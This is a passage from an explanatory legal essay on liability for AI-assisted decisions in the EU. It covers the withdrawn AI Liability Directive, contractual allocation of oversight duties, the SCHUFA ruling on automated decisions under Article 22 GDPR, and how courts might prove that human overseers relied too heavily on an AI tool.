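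In 2022, the Commission tried to make such claims easier by proposing an AI Liability Directive. Under certain conditions, the directive would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. For providers, the relevant faults included designing a system that did not allow effective human oversight. For deployers, they included failing to use or monitor the system according to its instructions.

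The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and nothing has replaced it (Bauer 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). The Product Liability Directive has similar presumptions, but only for claims against manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A patient who sues the hospital for a skipped check still has to prove causation under ordinary national rules.

### What a contract can shift

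The software firm's contract might assign responsibility for all human oversight to the employer. This can affect which of them ultimately bears a cost, but it does not bind the authority or an injured person. The AI Act mentions one situation in which a contract can allocate the obligations differently, which is when a company puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system. The European Commission text has no such wording for companies that substantially modify a system or give it a new purpose. The Product Liability Directive is stricter, because no contract term can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Whether one company can recover a regulator's fine from another depends on national law.

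Contracts can also give a buyer some assurance that oversight is real. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, models a firm that sells human backup for AI output and promises to pay if it fails. An outsider cannot easily judge the quality of the backup, but a large enough promised payment serves as evidence of it.

The required amount depends on how often the client can prove a failure. If a failure costs the client €100,000 and the client can prove four failures in ten, a promise to pay €100,000 is worth only €40,000 per failure on average. To cover the full loss, the firm would have to promise €100,000 / 0.4 = €250,000. A court might refuse to enforce a payment of two and a half times the loss. English courts can be more flexible. Since *Cavendish* (2015), they strike down such a clause only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted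 the upkeep of human expertise as such an interest. The model's figures are calibrations, not measurements, but the harder oversight failures are to prove, the larger the promise has to be, and a small firm may not have the money to honour it.

### The *SCHUFA* ruling and reviews in name only

Data protection law already applies to the employer and the software firm. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21), the Court of Justice made it much harder for a company to argue that it avoids this rule by having an employee sign each decision.

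SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency about the data behind the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

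On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If the lender's decision had been the only one, SCHUFA would not have had to comply with the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

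By the same reasoning, if recruiters almost always reject applicants who score below 30, a score of 29 may already be the decision, even if a recruiter signs the rejection. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and even then only with safeguards. An applicant can claim compensation for a breach if she proves that she suffered damage, which can include distress. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

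The employer would usually answer for this, because the software firm normally processes applications on the employer's instructions, whereas SCHUFA produced scores for its own business. A vendor that built its own profiles of job seekers and sold the scores to many employers would be closer to SCHUFA's position.

The Court did not say how often a company must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. If recruiters confirmed 2,970 of 3,000 proposed rejections, or 99%, an applicant would have a strong argument that the employer had done so. The employer could reply that the tool was accurate and the recruiters had checked its work, but it would need evidence, such as notes on individual applications or tests in which recruiters caught planted errors. It could also argue that *SCHUFA* concerned a separate company that supplied the score, and that the gap in protection does not arise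 when the employer controls the whole process. That distinction is fair, but the employer would still have to show that its own decision was not based solely on the score.

### Proving that an overseer relied too much on the machine

A single decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias. Suppose recruiters mistakenly reject 20 of every 100 strong applicants when they work alone, but 35 of 100 when the tool ranks those applicants low. The tool accounts for 15 of the 35 mistakes, or 43%. It causes 150 extra rejections per 1,000 such applicants, which is a serious problem. But any one of the rejected applicants would probably have been rejected anyway, so she cannot show that the tool more likely than not made the difference. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans in which automation bias accounted for a similar share, 45.5%, of the errors they made with AI assistance.

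*Automation Bias in the AI Act* discusses several ways around the problem, including a standard test of how prone an overseer or workplace is to automation bias. No such test exists yet, and courts might give it little weight. Psychologists still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, the best-known test of unconscious bias, predicts behaviour. That test also measures associations, whereas automation bias is mainly a matter of attention.

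Expert evidence on the conditions of oversight is more practical. When the science was uncertain in past cases, the Court of Justice considered the experts' credentials, their fields, and whether they worked for public or private institutions, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Evidence from an expert paid by the software firm might therefore carry less weight. The paper also suggests that European standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias, which would give experts on both sides a common starting point.

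The most promising answer is to avoid having to prove the bias in an individual case. If a provider's warnings must be effective, as the paper argues, an authority could ask the provider for evidence that they work and treat a lack of evidence as a sign of a breach. Similarly, if an employer gave one recruiter two days to review 4,000 applications, the authority could find that the employer had not given the "necessary support" without knowing what the recruiter thought about any of them.

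This approach helps authorities more than it helps people seeking compensation. A patient who sues a hospital for careless oversight still has to show that the carelessness caused her injury, and a 43% chance will often not be enough. Compensation also depends on the country. French courts can award part of the loss when someone's fault has deprived another person of a real chance of a better outcome, but German courts generally do not.
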